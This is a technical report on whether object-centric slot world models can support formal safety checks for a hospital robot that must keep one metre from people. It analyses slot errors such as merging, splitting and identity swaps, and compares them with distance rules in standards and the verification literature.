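# Object slots as units for auditing learned world models

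## What a world model, a safety specification and a slot are

An object-centric world model is a neural network that predicts how a scene will change and keeps a separate vector of numbers, called a slot, for each object it has picked out. Researchers build such models mainly for planning, so that an agent can try out a sequence of actions inside the model before it moves. The models also look useful for safety, because many safety rules concern objects (keep away from people, do not knock over the glass) and could be applied to the corresponding slots.

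The rest of this report uses one example. A mobile robot drives along a hospital corridor, sees through a forward-facing camera, and must stay at least one metre from every person. People walk towards it, stand in pairs, push trolleys and step out of doorways. Several times a second, the robot's planner proposes short sequences of speed and steering commands, and a learned model predicts the outcome of each. A checker then rejects any sequence predicted to bring the robot closer than one metre to a person. An auditor has to decide how far to trust this system.

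### One vector for the scene, or one for each object

Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, define a world model as a chain of three functions:

$$f = \mathrm{dec} \circ \mathrm{dyn} \circ \mathrm{enc}$$

The encoder turns the current camera image into a much shorter vector $z_t$. The dynamics function uses that vector to predict the next one, $z_{t+1}$, and the decoder turns the result into a predicted image. In models for robots, the dynamics function also takes the planned action as input. The numbers in $z$ are called latents. The network learns them from data, and no designer assigns them meanings. Training reduces the difference between the predicted image and the actual next image. This objective doesn't require any single latent to represent "distance to the nearest person", and usually none does, because neural networks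 tend to spread each feature of the world over many latents.

Peper and colleagues also write down what it would take for latents to have physical meaning. There must be a map $v$ from latents to physical variables such that

$$v(\mathrm{dyn}(z)) = \mathrm{dyn}_{\text{phys}}(v(z))$$

In the corridor, this means that letting the model predict one step ahead and then reading off where the people are gives the same answer as reading off where they are now and letting real physics run for one step. Without such a correspondence, the argument goes, calculating every state the model could reach proves nothing about the physical world.

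Most world models keep $z$ as one undivided vector. *GOLeWM* (Donninelli and Panizon, 2026) trained both kinds of state on a shared encoder. Its undivided state is a single embedding of 192 numbers for the whole scene. Its slot state, for a task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block, has four slots of 128 numbers each. The undivided state would encode two nurses, a trolley and the glare on the floor in the same 192 numbers. To enforce the one-metre rule there, an engineer trains a classifier on the entire vector to output "too close" or "far enough".

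*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) studies controllers of this type and distinguishes two ways they fail. An estimation gap exists when the observations are not enough to tell whether the robot is breaking the rule right now, as when a person is standing just behind it, out of the camera's view. A prediction gap exists when a violation is obvious once it happens but cannot be reliably predicted from the available observations, as when someone steps out of a doorway. Slots fix neither gap, but they might fix another problem. A classifier over the whole scene returns a single verdict, and when that verdict is wrong, nobody can tell from it which person the model missed.

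With slots, the state is a set of vectors $\{s_1, \dots, s_K\}$. A readout, usually a small trained network, computes a property, such as position or class, from one slot. For every slot that the readout classifies as a person, the rule requires a distance of at least one metre to the robot. Each alarm identifies a slot, and the auditor can look up which part of the image that slot covers.

### Slots, masks and patch features

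The usual way of making slots comes from *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020), in which slots compete for parts of the image over several rounds. The slots share one format and have no fixed order, so any slot can represent any object. The designer chooses how many there are. Nobody has to define objects for the network. This is convenient, but it also means that an "object" in such a model is whatever grouping of the image helped it in training. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) describes slots as "object-centric components rather than guaranteed physical-instance segmentations".

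In *SOLD*, Mosbach, Ewertz and colleagues (2024) built a slot-based world model of a simulated robot and found that most slots held distinct objects, while three held different parts of the robot. They count this as a strength, since it makes sense to represent a gripper jaw separately. Splitting a person in the corridor across three slots is more awkward, because if the readout recognises the torso as a person but not the outstretched arm, the checker measures the metre from the wrong place.

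A mask is the region of the image that belongs to a slot. In the design of Locatello and colleagues, the decoder turns each slot into a small picture with three channels for colour and one for the mask, then rescales the masks so that they add up to one at every pixel. The encoder's attention step also produces masks. To measure whether slots split or merge objects, researchers compare the model's masks with those people have drawn around the true objects in labelled datasets. Patch features are vectors that a pretrained vision network, such as DINOv2, computes for small squares of an image. Two squares on the same coat can have similar features even if their colours differ because one is in light and the other in shadow. This helps explain a 2023 finding by Seitzer and colleagues, recounted in *Slot-JEPA*, that a slot model that learns to reconstruct pretrained features instead of raw colours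 can pick out object-like components in real photographs.

### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest statement of the demand that a world model be open to audit. Because testing can find failures but cannot show that none are left, the paper asks for a quantitative guarantee made from three components. The world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The specification formally states which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof that others can check, that the system meets the specification *relative to the world model*.

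Because of that qualifier, a proof can be valid while the woman by the lift is still in danger. The proof establishes only that the robot keeps its metre of distance in every future the model allows, and the encoder may never have represented her. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound that accounts for such errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a property proved over $n$ steps holds in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $n = 100$, the bound is about 0.90, which is a weak guarantee for a robot that drives all day.

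Two of their requirements are directly relevant to slots. First, the world model must describe the world in enough detail to express the specification, so a rule about every person needs a state in which people can be picked out. Second, the designers' assumptions may hold only part of the time, so the model, or at least the aspects of it that matter for safety, should be "auditable or monitorable at run time", meaning while the system is operating.

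They also rank approaches to world models by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. The right-hand column below shows their levels applied to the corridor.

| Level | World model | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; the assumptions are implicit in the training data | A steering network that imitates past drives |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A network that predicts the next camera images |
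| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, tested on the credence it gives to specific human-made models | Learned theories of how people walk, tested against published pedestrian models |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that domain experts have fully audited | An explicit model of walking and braking that specialists have checked throughout |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they soundly abstract physical law | Equations of motion that provably omit nothing physics permits |
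| 5 | None; the specification covers all possible worlds | A rule proved for any corridor whatever |

By these definitions, a slot-based model belongs at level 1. Its state is divided into pieces, but a neural network still computes each piece from the image, and another network, typically a transformer, computes how the pieces move and interact. Neither network is a causal model that an expert could read through and approve. An expert can examine the state object by object, which might justify a slightly higher rating, but level 3 requires a full audit, and the slots don't reveal how the model computes the dynamics.

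The run-time demand is easier to meet because it covers only the relevant aspects of the model. A monitor can compare a person's current position with the one the model predicted a second ago, and slow the robot if the two do not match. With an undivided vector, someone must first train a readout to extract the person. The comparison also requires the slot to have stayed with the same person for that second.

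Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model could specify a set of possible behaviours for people instead of predicting precisely what they will do. The verifier then checks the rule against every behaviour in the set, which might include walking in any direction at up to two metres per second. The learned dynamics would have much less to predict, but more would depend on the encoder, which must still supply the number of people and their present positions.

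Specifications also have levels. Level 3 covers hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to put in a formal language. The rule "at least one metre" would be at level 3 if a trusted instrument reported where the people were. When "person" and "position" come from readouts on slots, the rule moves to level 4, where logical rules rely on uninterpreted neural components to connect human concepts to physical states. The scale ranks approaches by the safety they would give *if successfully implemented*, so the higher level doesn't mean the evidence is stronger. Success here depends on those uninterpreted components.

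The scale for verifiers runs from 0, no quantitative guarantee, to 10, a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need level 8 or above, which means at least a known bound on how much of the state space the checks have covered. Writing safety rules in formal notation is not enough to reach that level. *SENTINEL* (2025), a framework for evaluating robot agents, writes its rules in temporal logic, a formal language for what must hold over time, but it checks them on sampled trajectories and so disclaims any formal guarantee.

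### What became of the programme

Dalrymple ran a programme to build such systems at ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, but the programme has since moved away from robots. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, a November 2025 interview, he said the agency had abandoned its machine-learning strand just before applications closed because he expected to select no team, as general frontier models looked likely to gain the needed abilities anyway. According to *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's page for the £59m programme, the agency then dropped a planned second call for applications in physical systems and put £22m into eight cybersecurity projects.

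Nora Ammann is now director, and Dalrymple remains as an adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann reports that £18m once meant for machine learning now goes to tools for formal modelling and proof. She also thinks a timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers" is less likely than before. The programme ends in late 2027, and "robotics in human environments" remains as one entry in a long list of example domains. The choice of cybersecurity also makes sense on technical grounds, because a program has an exact text that one can prove things about, while a physical space such as a corridor does not.

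The revised thesis keeps the part most relevant to an auditor. Ammann writes that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust rests increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, and people have to examine those carefully. For a slot model, the assumption that each slot holds one whole object is a prime candidate for such examination.

### Easier to inspect is not the same as proved

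Those who build slot models hope that working with separate objects will make the models easier to inspect. Donninelli and Panizon write that "object-level predictions make a plan easier to inspect" because they show how the model expects individual things to move under a proposed sequence of actions. The plain-language summary of *SOLD*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, says that what goes on inside the agent is "easier for people to inspect" because it works with separate objects.

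The evidence for these statements is suggestive. In a block-pushing task, Mosbach and colleagues plotted which slots the agent's policy drew on when it chose an action. The policy gave most of the weight to the robot and the green cube it had to push, and very little to the distracting objects. It also gave some weight to a red sphere marking the goal, although other things had hidden the sphere for fifteen steps. A plot like this can direct an auditor to the right place, but it does not measure how often an auditor would catch a bad plan.

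Inspection also takes more work in some models than in others. SOLD has a decoder, which can turn a predicted slot into a picture with a mask. GOLeWM trains without a decoder, so a predicted slot is a list of 128 numbers until someone fits a readout to it. Even then, a slot may carry information about more than one object. Donninelli and Panizon found that the slot focused on the pusher also carried information about the block's position.

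Nobody seems to have gone from inspection to proof. Searches of preprints up to December 2026 turned up no work that formally verifies a specification over slots, though one may exist elsewhere. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) calls for learned world models open to formal analysis, but as a research vision. The work that comes closest each time lacks one of the ingredients:

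- *Neurosymbolic Object-Centric Learning with Distant Supervision* (2025) does apply a logical theory to slots, and gives each slot a probability of being a real object at all. It uses the logic to predict labels for images and does not address safety.
- Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control*, write safety rules for robots in first-order logic, the language of "for every" and "there exists". Their objects come from Grounding DINO, a pretrained detector, and each condition receives a degree of truth between 0 and 1, for instance 0.9 for "the robot will collide with the obstacle". That explains an alarm well, but a bound on the probability of harm would need further argument.
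- *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) offers probabilistic safety guarantees for planning in a learned latent space. There a trained classifier on the latent state stands in for the rule.

*Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) describes a filter that keeps a robot clear of moving objects while changing its commands as little as possible, much as the corridor robot would need. The paper's first assumption is that the set of objects is specified independently of the predictions, with a known radius for each, and its safety claim covers only the objects in that set. A slot model, however, has to produce the set from pixels several times a second.

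## Writing a safety requirement over objects and what it demands of slots

The corridor robot's rule fits on one line:

$$\Box\,\forall x\,\bigl(\mathrm{person}(x)\rightarrow \mathrm{distance}(\mathrm{robot},x)\ge 1\bigr)$$

The box $\Box$ means "always", so whatever follows must hold at every time step, including the future steps that the model predicts. The symbol $\forall x$ means "for every object $x$ in the scene". The predicate $\mathrm{person}(x)$ is true if $x$ is a person. The term $\mathrm{distance}(\mathrm{robot},x)$ is a number of metres, and comparing it with 1 gives a second predicate. The arrow means "if ... then", so the bracket is false only when $x$ is a person less than a metre from the robot. A trolley satisfies it at any distance.

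Because $\Box$ comes before $\forall x$, the checker makes a new list of people at every step. If $\forall x$ came first, the formula would cover only the people present at the first step and track them from there, so it would miss a nurse who stepped out of a doorway later. Putting $\Box$ first also means the perception system doesn't have to establish that the person in one frame is the same as the person in the next.

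The formula leaves open where the list of objects comes from.

### Languages that already quantify over objects

Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, designed a language for rules of this kind, Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL). An STPL checker goes through a recording frame by frame. Each frame comes with a set of detected objects, and each object has an identifier and attributes such as its class, the detector's confidence in that class and a bounding box. In STPL the corridor rule becomes

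$$\Box\,\forall id\,\bigl(C(id)=\mathrm{Ped}\rightarrow \mathrm{Dist}(id,\mathrm{CT},\mathbb{U},\mathrm{CT})\ge 1\bigr)$$

where $C$ gives the class, Ped stands for pedestrian, and Dist measures from the centre (CT) of the person's box to the centre of the coordinate system, which is the vehicle itself. The engineer can choose an edge of the box instead of its centre.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues assume that a tracking algorithm gives each object a unique identifier in all frames. In their case study they also assume that the "Object detector always detects objects". They point out that only some requirements depend on the identifiers. The identifiers are necessary for a rule that an object must keep its class until it disappears, but not for the corridor rule or a rule that all objects must stay inside a given rectangle.

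Where identifiers are unreliable, Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest checking a later frame for an object of the same class whose box overlaps the old one, rather than for the same identifier. This works if the frame rate is high enough. In a corridor, though, the formula would also accept the wrong person whenever two people cross in front of the camera, because their boxes overlap and both are pedestrians.

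*SENTINEL*, the framework that checks robot agents on sampled trajectories, gets its objects from a simulator. Experts wrote templates with placeholders, such as

$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\mathrm{NextTo}(\text{Liquid},\ \text{Electronics})$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ is another way of writing $\Box$ and $\neg$ means "not". For each scene, the software looks up which objects the simulator has placed there and puts them into the templates. A room with a stove and a washing machine, both tagged as dangerous appliances, yields one rule for switching off the stove and another for the washing machine. One of the example rules closely resembles the corridor's: while a heat source is on, every object near it must keep a minimum distance. The simulator's records supply the objects and their true positions, so errors of perception never enter the check.

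Someone still has to write the formula correctly. *SENTINEL* had language models translate safety rules from plain English and compared the results with experts' versions. Claude Sonnet 4 produced an equivalent formula for 97% of the rules about the order of actions, but for only 74% of those that forbid a state at all times. For GPT-5 the figures were 99% and 37%. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 translated 71% and 76% of all the rules correctly. Prohibitions that apply only under a condition were harder than unconditional ones, and "if $x$ is a person" is such a condition. An auditor who receives a machine-written specification should therefore check it first.

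Rules can also be written without objects. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, compare embeddings, which are vectors that a pretrained network computes for a whole image. "Near the obstacle" then means that the current image's embedding is close to that of a reference photograph. In one example, a robot's gripper must not grasp an object, and reference images show the object ungrasped. The rule requires the embedding distance to stay within a threshold of 0.409. Over four steps the distances are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the robot breaks the rule at the last step, when the gripper closes.

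This saves building a separate detector for each concept. But 0.409 is not a distance in metres, and the formula has no "for every" quantifier. To enforce the corridor rule, an engineer would have to collect reference images of people standing too close, alone and in groups, and hope that each new case resembles one of them. Kapoor and colleagues cite STPL as a logic that can quantify over objects.

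### What the formula demands when x is a slot

Since the specification has to be written in the world model's own terms, as Dalrymple and colleagues require, $x$ must now range over slots, and readouts must take the place of the predicates:

$$\Box\,\forall i\,\bigl(\hat{p}(s_i)\rightarrow \hat{d}(s_i)\ge 1\bigr)$$

Here $\hat{p}(s_i)$ is true if the readout classifies slot $i$ as a person, and $\hat{d}(s_i)$ is the distance that the readout computes from that slot. A checker can evaluate this formula, but the original formula is the one that protects the people in the corridor. For any rule about objects, the slot version can safely replace the original only if five conditions hold. The list and the worked cases that follow are this report's own derivation, not a published result.

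1. Every relevant object has a slot.
2. Each object has only one slot.
3. Each slot holds only one object.
4. A slot stays with its object from one step to the next.
5. The readouts return the right class, position and other properties.

The one-metre rule requires less of the slots. For each person closer than a metre, the readouts need only return "person" and a distance below one metre for at least one slot. Several slots may represent the same person, and a person may change slots between steps. But because $\Box$ covers future steps, these requirements also apply to predicted slots, which cannot yet be compared with an image.

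Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, proved that under certain assumptions a network will meet the first three demands. Their definition, slot identifiability, requires that for each true object $k$ there is exactly one slot $j$ such that

$$\hat{z}_j = h_k(z_k)$$

where $z_k$ holds the object's true properties, $\hat{z}_j$ is the content of the slot, and $h_k$ is a smooth function with a smooth inverse. The slot then contains everything about its own object and nothing that belongs only to another.

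The proof makes two assumptions about how a scene turns into an image. Each pixel depends on at most one object, which prevents two slots from jointly producing one object. The pixels of an object also cannot be divided into groups that share no information, which prevents two objects from being treated as one. The network must lose no information about the image, and each pixel its decoder produces must depend on at most one slot.

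A hospital corridor will often violate these assumptions. In a glass door, one person's reflection can overlap the view of another person, so a single pixel depends on both. If A completely hides B, no network can recover B's position from the image. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2023) considers incomplete coverage, where objects in the training scenes take all their possible values but not in every combination. The earlier result still holds for such scenes, but extending it to the missing combinations requires further conditions.

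Even where the theorem of Brady and colleagues applies, slots have no fixed order, so a slot number doesn't identify an object. A might be in slot 1 now and in slot 3 a moment later. Because $h_k$ is unknown, getting a position in metres still takes a trained readout. The theorem also assumes that the number of objects is fixed in advance, while people in a corridor come and go.

### Two people in the corridor

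Suppose A stands 0.8 m in front of the robot and B stands 2.4 m in front. The robot is too close to A, so the checker should raise an alarm. The table shows how each slot error affects four kinds of rule. "Centre" is the distance to the middle of whatever a slot covers, counting only slots that the readout classifies as people. "Nearest foreground point" is the distance to the closest point in any slot other than the background.

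| State of the slots | Smallest centre distance | Nearest foreground point | People counted | Rules about "the same person" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One slot for each person | 0.8 m, alarm | 0.8 m, alarm | 2 | Work as intended |
| One slot covers both A and B | 1.6 m, no alarm | 0.8 m, alarm | 1 | Cannot separate A from B |
| Two slots each cover part of A | About 0.8 m, alarm | 0.8 m, alarm | 3 | Treat A as two people |
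| The background slot absorbs A | 2.4 m, no alarm | 2.4 m, no alarm | 1 | Lose A |
| A and B swap slots | 0.8 m, alarm | 0.8 m, alarm | 2 | Confuse A with B |
| The readout takes A for a trolley | 2.4 m, no alarm | 0.8 m, alarm | 1 | Lose A |

Merging damages the centre rule most. The 1.6 m figure is the midpoint between A and B. With A at 0.8 m, the midpoint passes the test whenever B is at least 1.2 m away, which is true of almost any second person in view.

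A readout might instead weight the average by image area. A is a third as far away as B, so it takes up about nine times the area. The mean is then 0.96 m, which is 4 cm below the alarm threshold, and the alarm sounds. But at 0.8 m, the edge of the image will probably cut off part of A. If it cuts off half, the weights are 4.5 to 1, the mean is 1.09 m, and there is no alarm. A trained readout might not compute either average. If it was trained only on slots that held one person, its output for a slot that holds two could be anything.

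Fragmentation doesn't stop the alarm as long as the readout still classifies the nearest piece as a person. It can even help catch a violation that a single slot would miss. If A's body is centred at 1.1 m but one hand reaches to within 0.7 m, a single slot for A passes the centre test, but a separate slot for the arm may fail it and raise the alarm.

When a model splits one person across two slots, it counts too many people, and the consequence depends on the rule. If a rule allows at most two people in the lift with the robot, splitting one of two people causes a false alarm. The error is worse when a rule requires at least three staff to be present before the robot moves a bed, because the model can count two staff as three and miss the violation. Ordinary detectors can make the same mistake. Hekmatnejad and colleagues list the detections for six frames of KITTI, a dataset of street scenes,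 and in three of those frames a "pedestrian" box lies entirely inside a "cyclist" box, probably because the detector counted one rider twice.

When the background slot absorbs A, the checker tests only B, finds 2.4 m and passes the robot. If B then walks away, no person slots are left, and the rule passes again because STPL defines "for every object" as "there is no object that fails". Logicians call this vacuous truth. It happened in the KITTI example, where a rule about pedestrians detected with a confidence above 0.8 passed because the recording contained no such pedestrian. Logging the number of objects checked alongside each "pass" would at least let an auditor notice these cases.

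STPL can also express consistency checks that need no labelled data. One rule requires that any car driving towards the vehicle must already have existed in the previous frame. Hekmatnejad and colleagues applied it to two frames from nuScenes, another driving dataset. A car visible to the camera was labelled only in the second frame, and the check correctly failed. In the corridor, a similar check would flag a person who suddenly appears in the middle of the view. It would not flag the person until they appeared, and it would never flag someone whom the model treats as background in every frame.

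An identity switch leaves the set of distances unchanged at 0.8 m and 2.4 m, so the basic rule still works. But suppose the robot has stopped for A and may move off only when A is at least two metres away. If A and B swap slots, A's former slot now gives 2.4 m, and the check passes while A is still 0.8 m away. The basic rule would catch this case, provided it remains in force alongside the new one.

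The KITTI frames contain a real identifier switch. In one frame, identifier 3 belongs to a pedestrian whose box begins 911 pixels from the left edge. In the next, 0.04 seconds later, it belongs to a different pedestrian, whose box begins at 541 pixels. The recording passed a rule about objects that leave on the right of the image because the mixed-up identifiers hid the cases the rule should have covered.

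Readout errors, in the last row of the table, can be just as serious even when the slots are perfect. Hekmatnejad and colleagues recall the 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated Uber test vehicle struck a pedestrian. Its sensors had detected her, but the perception system failed to classify her consistently, so the car couldn't predict her path.

### Rules that survive badly formed slots

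The column for the nearest foreground point contains only one failure. If $M_i$ is the set of points that foreground slot $i$ covers, and $d(p)$ is the distance from the robot to point $p$, then

$$\min_i \min_{p\in M_i} d(p) \;=\; \min_{p\in M_1\cup\dots\cup M_K} d(p)$$

The right-hand side depends only on which points belong to the foreground, not on how the slots divide them, so splitting or merging slots cannot change the result. The only failure in the column is assigning foreground points to the background slot, which can change it. The opposite mistake, assigning a patch of floor just ahead of the robot to a foreground slot, causes needless stops. The rule also needs a distance for each point, from a depth sensor for example, because using a single position for each slot would bring back the merging problem.

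An object's nearest point is a better measure of danger than its centre. In *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective*, Deng, Qi and colleagues at Waymo (2021) define an object's distance by the closest point on its boundary. They tested whether checking for collisions with the vehicle gave the same result using a detector's boxes as using the objects' true shapes. The boxes overlapped the labelled ones equally well whether the results agreed or not, with a mean intersection-over-union of 0.903 in one case and 0.904 in the other. But the mean error in distance was 0.114 m when the results agreed and 0.162 m when they disagreed. A mask can also overlap very well with an object and still give the wrong distance, for example if it misses a person's outstretched hand.

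Industrial safety practice already relies on the nearest point. Under ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people, the smallest distance $S$ between human and robot must always satisfy $S \ge S_p$, where $S_p$ is the protective separation distance, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 edition of the robot safety standard ISO 10218 adopts this method and gives the formulas in a binding annex. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes the method on a factory floor, where a laser scanner monitors two zones around the robot. The robot slows in proportion as the smallest distance to the operator shrinks across the outer zone, and it stops when the operator enters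 the inner zone.

Rules of this type can also be formally verified. In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) split a robot's controller in two. A large network processes images and instructions and passes a short vector to a small network, which outputs the action. In their indoor task, the small network also receives eleven distances from a laser scanner, and the collision rule refers only to distances, not to objects. The small network has only two layers of 32 units, so a verifier can search for regions of its input where it never outputs an unsafe action, whatever vector it receives from the large network. The guarantee for those regions is probabilistic. Elsewhere, a separate safeguard replaces unsafe actions as they arise. With both in place, Corsi and colleagues recorded no safety violations in any of their three simulated environments.

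The industrial method can depend on keeping track of who is who. The robot's maximum safe speed depends on how fast the person is approaching, and measuring that speed requires two positions of the same person. If A and B swap slots within a fifth of a second, B seems to approach at 8 m/s. Assuming one worst-case walking speed for everybody avoids the problem.

The safe-speed formula also includes an allowance for uncertain perception, which can absorb an error of a few centimetres. But the error from averaging over a merged slot has no such limit. It is 0.8 m when B stands at 2.4 m and 2.1 m when B stands at 5 m.

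A rule that ignores the difference between people and things can also be too restrictive. A robot that has to stay one metre from everything cannot get through a doorway less than two metres wide. To let it pass close to walls and trolleys but not to people, some component has to identify which points belong to a person. If the readout does this slot by slot, merging becomes dangerous again, because a slot that covers both A and her trolley may be labelled "trolley", and the rule would then ignore all of A's points.

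Requirements about counts, identities and the properties of individuals have no equivalent fallback. For example, "Keep two metres from anyone on crutches" works only if the crutches are either in the same slot as their user or linked to that person in some other way, and if the person walking alongside is in a different slot.

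## How Slot Attention divides an image into slots

Slot Attention takes a set of feature vectors, one for each small region of an image, and divides them among a fixed number of slots. Locatello and colleagues relate it to soft k-means, a clustering method in which a data point can belong partly to several clusters. Slot Attention has no built-in category for people, so the corridor robot gets one slot for each nurse only if each nurse's features form a separate cluster.

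### One round of the algorithm

An encoder network first turns the image into $N$ feature vectors $x_1,\dots,x_N$, one for each patch of the image. Slot Attention then draws $K$ starting slots $s_1,\dots,s_K$ at random from a normal distribution whose mean and spread it learned in training. It updates these slots in rounds of five steps each.

1. Learned matrices turn every patch into a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$, and every slot into a query $q_i$. Keys and queries serve for comparison, and values carry the information that a slot takes in.
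2. The algorithm scores how well each patch matches each slot. The score, or logit, is $M_{ji} = k_j\cdot q_i/\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the length of the vectors.
3. A softmax over the slots turns the scores for each patch into shares that add up to one:

$$A_{ji}=\frac{e^{M_{ji}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K}e^{M_{jl}}}$$

4. For each slot, the algorithm rescales its shares so that they add up to one over all patches, and uses them as weights in an average of the values:

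$$W_{ji}=\frac{A_{ji}}{\sum_{n=1}^{N}A_{ni}},\qquad u_i=\sum_{j=1}^{N}W_{ji}\,v_j$$

5. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a small network that blends an old vector with new input, combines $s_i$ with $u_i$. A second small network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), then adds a correction.

The slots compete in step 3, where one slot can gain a larger share of a patch only if others lose some of theirs. Ordinary attention normalises over the patches instead, so all the slots could concentrate on the same patch and ignore the rest. Slot Attention divides every patch fully among the slots, so a nurse's patches cannot drop out at this step, though they can end up in a slot that mostly covers the wall.

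Locatello and colleagues ran three rounds of attention. After the first, a single slot still covered parts of several objects, but by the second, the slots had begun to cover one object each. The GRU and the MLP process all slots the same way, so the slots differ only in their random starting values. Swapping the starting values of two slots also swaps their results, so slots have no fixed order.

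### Three patches and two slots

An example image has only three patches, two showing a nurse's blue tunic and the third showing a steel trolley. Slot 1 already resembles the tunic, and slot 2 already resembles the trolley.

| Patch | Logits for slots 1 and 2 | Share of slot 1 | Share of slot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunic, upper half | (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Tunic, lower half | (2, 0) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
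| Trolley | (0, 2) | 0.12 | 0.88 |

The share of 0.88 is $e^2/(e^2+e^0)$. Slot 1's shares add up to 1.88, and dividing each share by that total gives weights of 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The slot's new content therefore comes almost entirely from the tunic, with a little from the trolley.

Further rounds do not necessarily sharpen this division. *Understanding Clustering in Slot Attention via Particle Dynamics* (Joy, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) studies a version without learned parts, in which each logit is a dot product times a constant and each slot becomes its weighted average. If that version starts from the table above, slot 1's share of the tunic falls from 0.88 to 0.81 in the second round and keeps falling until both slots hold the same mixture. If the matching logits are 6 instead of 2, the share stays above 0.99. In the full algorithm, the learned matrices can set the scale of the logits.

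Apart from that, the learned parts seem to contribute little to the grouping. Joy and colleagues compared the two versions on PASCAL VOC, a set of labelled photographs, using patch features from a pretrained network. They measured mean best overlap (mBO), which is the overlap between each true object and its best-fitting slot mask, averaged over all objects. Overlap is the area the two share divided by the area they jointly cover. Full Slot Attention scored 38.3% and the stripped-down version 37.4%. This is one dataset and one type of feature, but it suggests that the features largely determine which patches are grouped together.

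Adding a third slot identical to the first changes the logits for a tunic patch to (2, 0, 2) and the shares to 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47. Slot 1 loses almost half of its share of the tunic, but its content barely changes, because step 4 rescales its shares of the three patches from 0.47, 0.47 and 0.11 to 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. Slot 3 gets the same average, so the two slots stay identical in every later round. The nurse therefore occupies two slots, and the competition does not penalise this duplication.

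The duplicate slot persists because step 4 makes up for any loss of share. Joy and colleagues also tried leaving out step 4, so that a slot with small shares received a small update. Slots then shrank towards zero and dropped out, including useful ones. Only a few stayed active, and mBO fell to 19.2%.

In practice, two slots never start exactly equal, but they can start close together. Jia, Liu and Huang (2022), in *Improving Object-Centric Learning with Query Optimization*, identify similar starting values as a reason slots compete for the same object, and replace the random draws with learned starting vectors. Two slots that start near the same nurse may also move apart, one towards the tunic and the other towards the trousers. Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026), in *When Slots Compete*, point out that the update rule never combines slots that cover the same object, and add a step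 that does. Theirs is one of several methods that adapt the number of slots to the image.

The same table can also describe a merging error. Suppose the first two patches show the tunics of two nurses in the same uniform. If their feature vectors are identical, so are their keys, and every slot gets the same share of both. No number of rounds can separate the patches unless their features differ, for example in the position information that encoders usually mix in.

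### The decoder and the loss

The learned parts get their values from a reconstruction task. The decoder of Locatello and colleagues copies each slot onto every point of a grid, adds a code for the position, and runs the same small network on each copy. If $c_i(p)$ is the colour that slot $i$ produces at pixel $p$, and $m_i(p)$ is its rescaled mask value there, the reconstructed image and the training loss are

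$$\hat{x}(p)=\sum_{i=1}^{K}m_i(p)\,c_i(p),\qquad \mathcal{L}=\sum_{p}\lVert\hat{x}(p)-x(p)\rVert^2$$

Training adjusts the encoder, Slot Attention and the decoder together to reduce $\mathcal{L}$, which compares only colours. When slots come to represent objects, they do so because each slot can hold limited information and the decoder draws each slot separately. Pixels that change together, such as those of a ball rolling across the image, take less information to describe in one slot than in two.

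But the loss doesn't rule out duplicates. If slots 1 and 3 both decode the tunic as blue with mask values of 0.5, the sum is the same blue that one slot would produce with a mask value of 1. If each slot reconstructs half of the nurse, the result is just as good, or possibly better, since two vectors can hold more detail than one.

Some failures show up in the loss, but a person split neatly between two slots does not. On one simple dataset, Locatello and colleagues found that training occasionally got stuck in a solution that cut the image into stripes. They could spot these runs during training because the reconstruction error was clearly higher.

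### From coloured shapes to photographs

Locatello and colleagues first tested Slot Attention on computer-generated scenes. They scored the results with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which measures how closely a model's grouping of pixels matches the true objects, with 0 for chance agreement and 100% for a perfect match. They left out background pixels, as in earlier work. The score was 98.8% on scenes with up to six simple solids, 91.3% on flat coloured shapes and 99.5% on Tetris-like pieces. The Tetris figure excludes one run out of five, in which the model divided the images into stripes. Removing colour from the scenes of solids made almost no difference (98.5%). On plain white shapes against black, which also lack shading, the score fell to 69.4%.

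Two details of these tests matter for the corridor. Each test used one more slot than the largest possible number of objects, which the researchers knew because the scenes were synthetic. Slot Attention also tended to spread a uniform background over all the slots instead of giving it its own slot. The score leaves out the background, so it does not reflect this, but a nurse's slot that also covers some floor can cause needless stops under the nearest-point rule.

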